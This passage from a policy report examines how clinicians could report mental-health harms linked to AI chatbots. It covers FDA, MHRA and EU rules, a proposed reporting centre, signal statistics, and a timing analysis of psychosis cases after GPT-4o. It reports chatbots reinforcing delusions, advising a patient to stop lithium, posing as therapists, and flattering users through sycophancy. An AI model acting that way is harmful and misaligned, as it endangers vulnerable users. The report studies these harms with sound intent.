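The FDA returned to monitoring in its discussion paper of August 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asked how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If it does, clinicians would have to report some of the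 harms that testing before sale used to catch.

The ideas for monitoring products after sale may require a new law, because Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks they may go beyond the FDA's current authority. The FDA says the paper doesn't address that question. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, including one from the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers.

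According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, hospitals want the FDA to adapt adverse event reporting to AI devices because products need to be checked for bias, invented answers and gradual changes in performance after they are in use.

### Whether health chatbots are already devices

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their health records and ask about test results. The company's announcement describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an article from a health law centre at Harvard, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the FDA should treat it as a device anyway. Their argument has four steps:

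1. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended use.
2. The FDA can infer that use from the product's design, the way the company distributes it and the company's knowledge of what customers do with it, as well as from advertising.
3. OpenAI knows that people routinely ask about their health, and a lack of safeguards against seeking a diagnosis is a design choice.
4. One medical function is enough to let the FDA claim authority over the product.

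The third step is the weakest. People also diagnose themselves with search engines and medical encyclopaedias, and a publisher doesn't become a device maker by failing to stop them. Martin and Peile reply that a health chatbot fits its answers to the user's own records, which is a real difference. But Congress has excluded some software from the legal definition of a device, including software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the word "device" should not cover tools outside that definition.

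The argument seems fairly strong for ChatGPT Health but much weaker for an ordinary chatbot. The hypothetical patient with the secret mission started by using the chatbot for work emails and never asked for a diagnosis, so his case might still fall outside the device rules even if Martin and Peile won in court.

In the meantime, a psychiatrist could name a general-purpose chatbot in the device section of Form 3500. The psychiatrist would first have to determine whether privacy rules allow the FDA to collect the report. The agency might then file it, but would have no clear power to make the company respond.

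### What the Yellow Card scheme covers

Britain makes a similar distinction. In January 2026 the MHRA invited people to report harm or distress from *regulated* digital mental health products through the Yellow Card scheme. Products that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a condition are usually medical devices and should carry a UKCA or CE safety mark. The agency warned that other products, which it describes as "wellbeing or lifestyle" products, may not have gone through the same checks. Most general-purpose chatbots make no medical claim and so fall outside the scheme.

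A GP can look up a product on the MHRA's public register before reporting. That works for a named therapy app, but it adds a step for a busy doctor, and with ChatGPT the GP would probably still have nowhere to send the report. Reporting is more complicated in Scotland, where health professionals report device problems to a separate body, the Incident Reporting and Investigation Centre, while patients use Yellow Card.

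The agency's work on these products will continue until autumn 2028 with £2 million from the charity Wellcome. The plans include an "AI airlock", in which companies test ways of managing AI risks under the regulator's supervision, according to its newsletter (MHRA, 2026). A national commission is also advising the MHRA on new rules for AI in health care. The newsletter mentions no plan to open Yellow Card to general-purpose chatbots.

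### Duties under EU and US state law

Some AI laws require companies to report incidents whether or not the product is a medical device. None of the four below gives clinicians a practical way to report a case like Ms A's.

| Law | What companies must report | Recipient | Can a clinician file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | National authorities | No, except to complain of a breach of the Act |
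| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office | No, with the same exception |
| California's SB 243 | Yearly figures and procedures on suicide | State Office of Suicide Prevention | No |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services | Yes, but few clinical cases could qualify |

The EU's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and some medical devices, but usually not general-purpose chatbots. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

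The EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful models have applied to new models since August 2025, and they define a serious incident to include one that leads indirectly to serious harm to someone's health. A psychotic episode that puts a user in hospital could therefore count. But the developer has to know about the episode before it can report it, and the Act has no form on which a psychiatrist could notify either the developer or the AI Office. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions in its discussion of whistleblowers, though a patient's delusion is not by itself evidence of a breach.

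Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user, to report each year on how they respond to suicidal users. The reports include how often the operator referred users to crisis services, but the law forbids personal details. Stanford HAI called this a step in the right direction but wanted more standardised reports that researchers could also see. A report might list 50,000 referrals in a year, but not whether any of those users later reached a hospital.

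SB 53 is unusual because it lets members of the public report incidents too. However, it covers incidents such as the theft of a model that leads to someone's injury, or an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so one patient's psychosis would not qualify.

Martin and Peile count more than 200 chatbot laws in 48 states, mostly on transparency, consumer protection and child safety. Some may not last, because a December 2025 presidential order authorised the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws.

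A US clinician can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices whether or not the product is a medical device. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they monitor harm to children from companion chatbots. It could act against an app falsely presented as a licensed therapist. But its complaints system is mainly for reporting fraud and has no staff to assess whether a chatbot worsened a patient's mania.

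### Reporting to the developer

The developer could act on a report fastest, because its staff may be able to read the conversation, identify the model version and change the product.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI all let users flag a bad reply from inside the conversation. This suits a user who has just been told the wrong dose of paracetamol, but it works much less well for a psychiatrist reporting harm to a patient. She would need access to the patient's chatbot account, and a complaint about one reply doesn't capture five weeks of lost sleep followed by a hospital admission. Company staff would also find it hard to tell her report from a prank.

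OpenAI could admit clinicians to a reporting form using the check it already has for verifying their status. In April 2026 it announced a free version of ChatGPT for verified US clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026). A useful form would work without the patient's login, give the clinician a case number, and prompt clinically trained staff to preserve the conversation if the patient has agreed.

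Clinicians also need to know where to send reports. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA's advisory committee that AI tools should have standard labels with the model's identifier, its limitations and the developer's contact details (Craven, 2025, *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*). Trainum was thinking mainly of clinical AI tools, but a chatbot's settings page could show the same information.

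Even a well-run company reporting form would have two serious drawbacks. The company would decide which cases to take seriously, knowing that those cases might appear in a lawsuit. It would also see only its own cases. If three chatbots from three companies each told one patient to stop taking lithium, each company would have a single odd report, and nobody would notice that all three chatbots shared the fault.

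Drug companies must pass serious, unexpected cases on to the regulator. Without a similar rule, a chatbot developer might not pass on the reports it receives.

### What independent bodies collect

| Body | What it collects | How it checks | Would it suit an unpublished clinical case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECRI | Problems with medical technology, from hospitals and clinicians | Its own investigators and laboratory tests | Probably |
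| AI Incident Database | Published accounts of AI harm, which anyone can submit | Editors review submissions | No, because it needs something published |
| OECD monitor | News stories | Software classifies each story and gives a reason | No |
| Human Line Project | Accounts from users, families and the press | Relies largely on what people say | Not without the patient's agreement |

ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, comes closest to what clinicians need. It ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026. It also runs a patient safety organisation, which could give some clinicians' reports legal protection. But it usually deals with technology in hospitals and clinics, and it can't compel OpenAI or Google to supply conversation logs.

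The two incident databases depend on press reports. A typical record is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 951*, about Character.AI chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed therapists. It draws on a warning from the American Psychological Association and mentions a 14-year-old in Florida who reportedly died by suicide. The words "allegedly" and "reportedly" are appropriate because the editors work from articles, without access to the boy's medical records or full conversations.

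The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a machine learning model to find and label news stories. In the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), the software classed one story as an incident because the chatbots' replies could reinforce delusions and the story described deaths. It gave a different label to an article that covered a safety job at OpenAI and described no actual harm. Publishing the reason for each label makes errors easier to spot. But the software works only from news stories, so it misses patients whom no journalist has heard about.

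No registry of AI-associated psychosis seems to take cases from clinicians in general. An article in Psychiatric Times found no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms of any kind as of October 2025. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes the name "digital psychopathovigilance" for such monitoring, which would systematically identify and study clinical harm linked to digital products without assuming that the products caused it.

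Aviation has a good model for an independent recipient. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US pilots, but NASA collects their confidential safety reports and removes the names before sharing them. Pilots can therefore describe their mistakes without writing directly to the FAA, which could take away their licences. A chatbot scheme could also separate collecting reports from regulating clinicians, which would reassure a psychiatrist who had failed to ask a patient about chatbots before the patient was harmed.

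### The case for a mandatory system

The main medical associations want more than voluntary reporting. In April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to three groups of lawmakers in Congress. *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots* lists its demands, including continuous safety monitoring and mandatory reporting of adverse events. The AMA also wants the FDA to review any chatbot that diagnoses or treats a mental health condition, even if it carries a disclaimer, because a casual conversation can turn into something like therapy within one session.

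The American Psychiatric Association (2025) asked the FDA in October for surveillance of mental health devices "similar to how the FDA monitors drugs for side effects". It also asked for records of what a model wrote and how users interacted with it. In a second letter that November, the American Psychiatric Association (2025) asked for a real-time reporting system. It acknowledged that many generative AI products will fall outside the FDA's authority, but said someone should still monitor them for harms such as suicidal thoughts.

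The argument for a legal duty on developers depends on five premises.

**Chatbots sometimes contribute to serious harm.** The bromide case, Ms A's logs and the two searches of hospital records support this. None is conclusive, but the premise is true if even some of the many suspected cases are real.

**Clinicians and companies each have evidence the other lacks.** A psychiatrist knows that the patient went to hospital, and the company knows which model he was using. This premise is the most secure of the five.

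**Companies won't disclose enough by choice.** A company that publishes its worst cases helps people who want to sue it, and looks more dangerous than a rival that publishes nothing. Stanford HAI notes that some companies have begun to release mental health statistics, but those figures only describe conversations, and the companies choose what to measure.

A duty on developers to report harms would work better if clinicians also reported them, because a regulator could then check whether the company had filed the cases that clinicians reported. A duty can lead to reports, as it does for medical devices, where nearly all reports come from manufacturers, which are required to file them. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is compulsory, as with some vaccine reactions.

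Whoever receives the reports should use them to prevent harm. That depends on money and staff, and no law can guarantee it. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the advisory committee that the FDA already has too few staff to monitor products that change so often.

If all five hold, the duty belongs with developers and operators. Clinicians could stay voluntary reporters, since there is little evidence that compelling them works. The California report also favours compulsory reporting by developers alongside voluntary reporting by users. Its four design questions could have these answers for chatbots:

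| Question | Companies | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Which events? | Deaths, hospital admissions and other serious harm that the company learns of | Any suspected harm, and near misses |
| What information? | Model version, instructions, memories and safety warnings | The short clinical core, with more detail later |
| Who reports? | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Who receives it? | A reporting centre and the regulator | The centre, which passes on copies |

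The California report recommends starting with a small, clearly defined set of harms and expanding it later, because some earlier schemes collected so much that important cases got lost. That advice suits reporting by companies, since a company facing penalties needs to know exactly what to report, but the clinicians' form can stay broader.

The report also suggests a possible exemption for developers who test a product thoroughly before release and publish a summary. This would be a mistake for chatbots, because testing can miss harm that builds up over months of conversation.

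### Cost, overload and liability

Reporting schemes can be expensive. The California report cites an estimate that mandatory reporting of cyberattacks to a US federal agency will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it predicts larger benefits. A scheme for clinicians' reports would be far smaller. It would need about 12 full-time reviewers if it received 20,000 reports a year and each took an hour to screen.

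A more serious objection is that there would be too many reports to review, though the number depends mainly on what triggers a report. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and one in 1,000 mentions suicide each week. If the company had to report every such conversation, it would file 100,000 reports a week, or 5.2 million a year. That is more than twice the number of device reports the FDA now receives, and reviewing them at an hour each would take about 3,000 people. Most would describe distress that the chatbot didn't cause. If the company had to report only when it learned of an actual injury, death or hospital admission, there would be few enough reports for people to read.

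A company could escape that rule by avoiding news of injuries. A reporting centre would close this loophole by sending the company every case clinicians report, because the deadline would start when the notice arrived.

Developers also fear that filing a report will look like admitting fault. US device rules state that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused harm, and a chatbot law could include the same provision. This provision wouldn't stop a patient's lawyer from using the facts, and it shouldn't, because doctors would lose trust in a scheme that kept their injured patients from learning what happened.

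Clinicians also worry about liability. Trainum told the committee that without more regulation, doctors bear the greatest legal risk from AI products, and the American Psychiatric Association wants the FDA to shift liability from clinicians and health systems to developers. That demand mainly concerns tools that clinics choose. A psychiatrist faces less risk when she reports a chatbot that the patient found independently, though the report may still show that she didn't ask about it at an earlier appointment. US aviation schemes give people who report limited immunity from penalties, and medical boards could offer similar protection for honest reports.

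### One form with several copies

An independent non-profit working under contract with a state health department could receive every report and decide who gets which parts. The contract would bring the non-profit under the privacy exception for public health authorities.

| Recipient | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Health department | The clinical report, without the patient's name | Warns doctors and the public |
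| Operator and developer | Product, month and type of harm; the conversation identifier only if the patient agrees | Check their records and reply to the centre |
| FDA | The report, if the product is a device or its maker makes medical claims | Applies the device rules |
| Public | Totals and short rewritten summaries | Lets outsiders examine the evidence |

The patient with the secret mission shows how this could work. He enters hospital on June 1, and the next day his psychiatrist completes the one-screen form. He is too ill to consent, so she leaves out the conversation identifier. The centre gives the case a number and sends the clinical report to the health department. It sends Chatbot X's operator a brief notice of a suspected reinforced delusion in May.

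On June 4 his wife sends her own report. The centre matches it to the existing case by age, sex, product and dates, and adds her account to that case rather than counting a second one. By June 16 he is well enough to sign an authorisation that allows the operator and the model's developer to investigate. The psychiatrist adds the identifier and the exchange about number plates, and the centre asks both companies to preserve their records.

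They have 15 days to send the centre the model version, the operator's instructions, any stored memories and their view of the case. The centre then tells the psychiatrist what they found and how many similar cases it has. She fills in one form and one follow-up, and does not have to work out whether Chatbot X is a medical device.

The most obvious weakness is that the companies could ignore the centre. Until a law requires them to answer, the centre could only publish how often each one replies. That might embarrass a large developer, but probably not the anonymous owner of a small companion app.

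The early notice to the operator also puts the patient's privacy at risk, because a detail such as the advice about lithium could let the operator find him in its logs before he has agreed. The centre could withhold such details until he signs, but this would delay a warning that might protect other users. It could instead send them under a contract that forbids the operator to search for him, though it would have trouble checking whether the operator complied.

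When several organisations receive a report, each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. The operator could blame the model, the developer could blame the operator's instructions, and the FDA could decide that the product isn't a device. For each urgent case, the centre should therefore name one organisation as responsible and set a deadline for its answer.

Fees from developers would give the centre a steady income but could compromise its independence by giving it a reason to avoid offending them. State funding could end after an election. A pilot in one state would be cheap enough to start without help from Congress or the companies, but it would cover only that state's patients, and a rare harm might produce one case there and forty in the rest of the country.

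## When reports add up to a warning

A centre that collected clinicians' reports about chatbots would have to decide when the reports justified a warning. As with drugs, the first step would be to find a signal, which is a possible new or changed link between chatbot use and harm that is worth investigating.

One report can be enough to act on. If a psychiatrist sends in a log in which a chatbot advises a patient to stop taking lithium, the centre can contact the developer the same day. Reports of delusions are harder to interpret because people also have delusions without using chatbots. The centre has to notice that a product has more of these reports than expected, and the expected number is difficult to estimate.

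### Why a pile of reports gives no rate

The number of reports about a product depends on how many people use it, what share of them it harms, and what share of those harms are reported. Suppose a centre has 300 reports about Chatbot A, which has 100 million users, and 30 about Chatbot B, which has 2 million. B has fewer reports but a higher rate, with 15 per million users compared with 3 for A.

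Those figures are still not rates of harm. If clinicians report 10% of the harms from A, which is famous, and 2% of those from B, the true rates are 30 and 750 per million. The centre would know only the report counts, 300 and 30. It would not know the denominator (the number of people exposed) or how many cases went unreported. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* cites potential underreporting as the reason the US device database cannot show how common any type of event is.

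### The proportional reporting ratio

Statisticians partly get around the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. They ask whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. In this invented example, a centre has received 1,000 reports:

| | Delusions | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 (*a*) | 170 (*b*) | 200 |
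| All other chatbots | 40 (*c*) | 760 (*d*) | 800 |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is the share for the product divided by the share for everything else:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Delusions account for 15% of reports on Chatbot X (30 of 200) and 5% of reports on the other chatbots (40 of 800). The ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 4.7. A common screening rule for drugs requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a statistical test suggesting that chance is an unlikely explanation. Chatbot X meets all three conditions, so a reviewer should read the 30 reports.

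A PRR of 3 does not mean that Chatbot X is three times as likely as the other chatbots to cause delusions, because the PRR does not account for how many people use each one. If Chatbot X has 20 million users and the others have 80 million, it has 1.5 delusion reports per million users and the others have 0.5. If it has 60 million users and the others have 40 million, it has 0.5 per million and the others have 1.0. The PRR is 3 in both cases.

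The ratio can also rise when a product gets safer. Suppose the developer stops Chatbot X from giving dangerous advice about poisons, and 100 of the 170 other reports disappear. Delusions now make up 30 of the remaining 100 reports, and the ratio doubles to 6.

This method cannot detect a harm that all chatbots share. If every product agrees too readily with deluded users, delusions might make up 20% of each product's reports, and every ratio would be 1. This is a serious weakness when the method is applied to chatbots, because developers train their models in broadly similar ways.

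Drug databases cover thousands of products, so no single product has much effect on the comparison group. A new chatbot centre might have reports on six products, with most of the reports about ChatGPT. Comparing a small companion app with "all others" would then mostly mean comparing it with ChatGPT, which people use for quite different purposes. Having few categories of harm also limits the ratio. If psychiatrists send most of the reports and 90% of those on other chatbots describe delusions, Chatbot X's ratio for delusions cannot exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.1, however dangerous the chatbot is.

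A narrower comparison can help test a signal. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found a signal of suicidal thoughts with semaglutide, a diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight. The signal persisted when the researchers compared semaglutide with two other diabetes drugs, dapagliflozin and metformin. A chatbot centre could similarly compare companion apps with each other, or one version of a chatbot with the previous version.

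### What the reports on AI devices contain

Comparisons also depend on what reporters write down. The closest existing test is the record for medical devices that use AI, and it is discouraging. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 such devices to 943 reports in the US device database from 2010 to 2023. They found more missing information than in reports on devices generally:

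| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing dates would matter most in a chatbot scheme, because comparisons between model versions would have to leave out about a third of the cases.

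Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a glucose monitor with a phone app, account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. (Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but their breakdown gives only 82% for the four most reported product types.) The gaps in the data may therefore partly reflect how two companies report. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since nobody knows how often people used them and their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

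Some of the reports were misleading even where the fields were complete. The database classified two events as deaths, both in users of the glucose monitor. In one, the report made clear that the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the woman's husband said she had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the device was involved. So a search for deaths linked to AI devices would return two cases that aren't evidence against the product. A form for clinicians could reduce such errors by recording the outcome separately from any suspicion that the product caused it.

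Other reports gave the manufacturer too little information to investigate. In one, the glucose monitor's maker wrote that the user had refused to help find the fault. Another described several unanswered attempts to follow up. Chatbot users who feel ashamed of what they typed may be at least as hard to reach.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other devices may be safe, hardly used, or harmful in ways nobody noticed, and we can't tell which from the lack of reports.

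Relevant reports are hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of several regulators' databases that required screening reports by hand, partly because the naming system for devices has no codes specific to AI. The researchers tried language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough. A chatbot centre could avoid this problem by giving each product and developer a code from the first day.

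### How publicity changes the count

News coverage can increase reports without any increase in harm, because doctors start looking for the problem and remember old cases. Drug safety researchers call this stimulated reporting, or notoriety bias. Suppose newspapers run a series about Chatbot X and delusions, and reports of delusions linked to it double from 30 to 60 while everything else stays the same. Delusions then rise to 60 of the chatbot's 230 reports, and the PRR goes from 3 to 5.2.

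This may have happened with the weight-loss drugs. Regulators reviewed a possible link with suicide in 2023 and 2024, amid heavy press coverage. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found that reports of suicidality in the US drug database were concentrated in the most recent years, when both attention and use were rising. It also found a raised ratio for completed suicide with liraglutide, but this was based on 14 reports, and the analysis describes the signal as statistically fragile.

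Better evidence has mostly not confirmed the link. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide* cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies that found no significant difference in suicidal thoughts or completed suicide between people on these drugs and people on other treatments for obesity or diabetes. A subgroup analysis found that suicide was more frequent with liraglutide than with semaglutide, so the question is not entirely settled. According to the paper, safety alerts could conceivably have prompted a temporary spike in reports.

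The centre should still keep reports that arrive after publicity. When most harms go unreported, a news story may prompt doctors to send in real cases they would otherwise have ignored. The centre should record the date of the event and the date of the report separately, and keep a list of major news stories and its own alerts. If reports jump in June but most of the events happened over the previous two years, doctors are probably catching up on old cases. If the events cluster in May, a change to the product becomes a more plausible cause.

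Press accounts of chatbot harm have their own biases. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News for specific cases of psychiatric crisis linked to a chatbot. They screened the first 100 results for each query, using a private browsing window to keep earlier searches from affecting the results. Of 214 articles in English or French, 71 qualified, describing 36 separate cases. Two people coded each article.

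The search went back to November 2022, but every qualifying article appeared between September 16, 2025 and January 19, 2026. Newspapers had covered chatbot-linked deaths before September 2025, so the method evidently favoured recent stories.

Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric admission. These figures count articles, not individual people, though the review's abstract calls them "cases". Several outlets often covered the same death. Among the articles with a known severity, 19 of 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults aged 18 to 64.

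Lawsuits probably explain much of this pattern. They came up in 42 of the 45 articles where the coders recorded anything about legal action. A lawsuit gives a journalist a named family, a written complaint and often a transcript, and a family is more likely to sue over a death than over a hospital stay. In the Danish hospital records, by contrast, delusions were more common than suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

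The articles also left out much of what an assessor needs:

- The person's psychiatric history was unknown or not reported in 38 of the 71.
- Only 4 of the 71 mentioned another possible explanation.
- The length of use was unknown in 32, and its intensity in 31.
- The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of 61, and police or medical records in just one.

The journalists were still cautious in their wording. They usually wrote "alleged", and only 5 of 61 articles stated that a chatbot had caused the harm. But a reader who isn't told about a person's earlier illness may well still blame the chatbot. Chung and colleagues treat the articles as a source of hypotheses, which seems right because the articles could alert a centre to a kind of harm but not show how common it is.

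Clinicians' impressions differ too. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Harvard Gazette that he expected a wave of patients when he read about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came. Clinicians at Vanderbilt, however, searched their records after noticing a rise in patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News. These accounts are compatible, because the Vanderbilt search found 28 cases of AI psychosis in more than three years, or fewer than one a month in a very large service, and a smaller clinic might easily see none.

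### The timing of the Vanderbilt cases

Of those 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers noted that this coincided with the model's documented sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The timing could mean that GPT-4o made more people ill, but how strongly it supports that conclusion needs checking.

The study ran for 1,231 days, from December 1, 2022 to April 15, 2026, and 702 of those days (57%) came after GPT-4o's release on May 13, 2024. If cases had occurred at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 would have come after the release. The chance of 24 or more would be roughly 1 in 800, so the increase probably wasn't due to luck.

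The obvious candidate is the number of people using chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the day before the study period began, so use started from almost nothing. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* reports that weekly users grew from about 200 million to 900 million over roughly a year and a half, ending in early 2026. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives a figure of 700 million for a point in between.

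A rough model needs only the average number of users in each period. A steady rise from 200 million to 900 million gives an average of 550 million for the later period. The average for the earlier period is a guess, but it was very probably below 200 million. If each user's risk stayed constant, the expected split between the periods would be proportional to each period's average number of users multiplied by its length in days.

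| Assumption | Cases expected after GPT-4o's release |
|---|---|
| Same number of cases every month | 16 |
| 200 million users before, 550 million after | 22 |
| 100 million users before, 550 million after | 25 |
| Actual number | 24 |

Growth in use could therefore explain the whole excess without any difference between models. These figures are worldwide, and use in Tennessee may have grown faster or slower. Some patients may also have used other chatbots. But if risk stayed constant, the expected number of cases would reach 24 with average use only about 4.5 times higher in the later period, which is well within the range of the figures.

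Other changes have a similar effect. People may have used chatbots more intensively as they became familiar with them. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, though the analysis excluded anyone who stopped sending messages for 28 days after creating an account. Clinicians also became more likely to ask about chatbots once "AI psychosis" was in the news, and the search could find only what they wrote down.

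None of this rules out harm from GPT-4o, because 28 cases and such uncertain figures for use are also consistent with a model that raised the risk by half. The period after May 2024 is also a poor stand-in for exposure to GPT-4o, because more than a third of it came after August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. The update that made GPT-4o especially flattering lasted only days.

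A proper test of whether GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models would need the date of each patient's first symptom, the model that patient was using, and the number of people using each model at the time. If it was, cases per user should have risen when people moved to GPT-4o and fallen when they moved away. A hospital that sees about one case a month would struggle to detect either change, so researchers would have to pool cases from many hospitals.

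### Denominators that only developers hold

Developers can count how many people used each version of a model in a given month, and for how long. Outsiders mostly have occasional totals from press releases. OpenAI's June 2026 figures show each region's growth relative to July 2023 but not its number of users, so a fivefold increase could mean growth from 1,000 users to 5,000 or from 10 million to 50 million. The figures also exclude anyone under 18, the group at the centre of many of the news stories.

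A centre would need monthly user counts by country, age group and model version, and preferably hours of use. A developer could supply these without disclosing any conversations. If the developer thought the numbers might be commercially sensitive, the centre could keep them confidential and publish only the resulting rates, or accept rounded numbers. Even a count accurate to within 20% would be far better than none, since the uncertainty about underreporting is much larger.

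Developers can also search conversations for signs of distress. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company gave these estimates for users active in a given week:

| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
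| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The total of 800 million users comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week* (2025). The rows cannot be added together because some people show more than one kind of sign.

These figures describe what people typed and are not counts of harm. Many of these people would have been manic or suicidal if ChatGPT had never existed, and someone who writes about a plan for suicide may get a helpline number and call it. The figures also cover a single week. Multiplying them by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person can appear in more than one week.

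Many of the people flagged may not be ill. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, it would correctly identify 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flag 9,999 who are healthy, so about 1% of the positive results would be correct. OpenAI didn't publish its system's error rates, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the 560,000.

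The estimates can also miss harm. The man with bromide poisoning may have asked a calm question about salt, which a search for signs of psychosis would not have flagged.

No newer estimates of the same kind seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Chakarian (2026) writes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. The company had warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones because its methods would change. If a new figure were 0.04%, the fall from 0.07% could mean fewer people in crisis or a stricter definition.

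These searches would be more useful for comparing versions of a model. If a developer ran the same detector on conversations that similar users had with an old model and a new one, many of the detector's errors would affect both sets of conversations equally. The developer could then compare how often each model agreed with users who seemed deluded. It would still need reports from clinicians to learn whether those users came to harm.

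### Estimating how many cases nobody reported

Two incomplete lists of cases can sometimes reveal how many cases are on neither. Suppose a registry has 60 cases of AI-associated psychosis from one region, and a search of the region's hospital records finds 40. Twelve patients are on both lists.

The registry therefore contains 12 of the 40 patients in the records, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all cases, its 60 cases imply a total of 60/0.3 = 200. The general formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

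60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Together, the lists include 88 different patients, which leaves about 112 of the estimated 200 cases missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Because only 12 patients appear on both lists, the estimate is imprecise, and chance alone gives a range of roughly 120 to 265 for the total.

The estimate also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a patient more or less likely to be on the other. This is doubtful for chatbots. A psychiatrist who has written "ChatGPT" in a patient's notes is more likely to file a report too, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the overlap were 24, the estimate would fall to 100. If the two lists draw on separate groups, the estimate is too high. A registry supplied mainly by private therapists might share only four patients with the hospital,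 which would raise the estimate to 600.

Both lists must also cover the same place and period and use the same definition of a case. Staff have to match patients across the lists correctly, which is hard when the registry holds no names. If they miss 4 of the 12 matches because an age or date is wrong, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. A hospital could reduce the privacy problem by doing the matching itself and giving the registry only the totals.

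The hardest cases to account for are those that neither list could have included. Suppose chatbots contribute to psychosis in 1,000 people, but clinicians ask only 100 of them about chatbot use. If each list independently includes half of those 100, the lists will have 50 names each and 25 in common, and the formula will give a total of 100, leaving out the other 900 people.

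## How reports could be used to test and train models

A change to a model affects everyone who uses it, including people who would never hear a public warning. A developer with a detailed clinical report could try to find out why its chatbot gave a harmful reply and then make similar replies rarer, mainly through post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text.

### How post-training works, and how it went wrong in April 2025

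A model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. It can then continue a conversation, but not reliably in a helpful or safe way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains it further:

1. People or existing models write ideal replies to many kinds of message, and the new model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes its own replies to further messages.
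3. The company scores each reply, for instance on whether it is correct, safe and popular with users.
4. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

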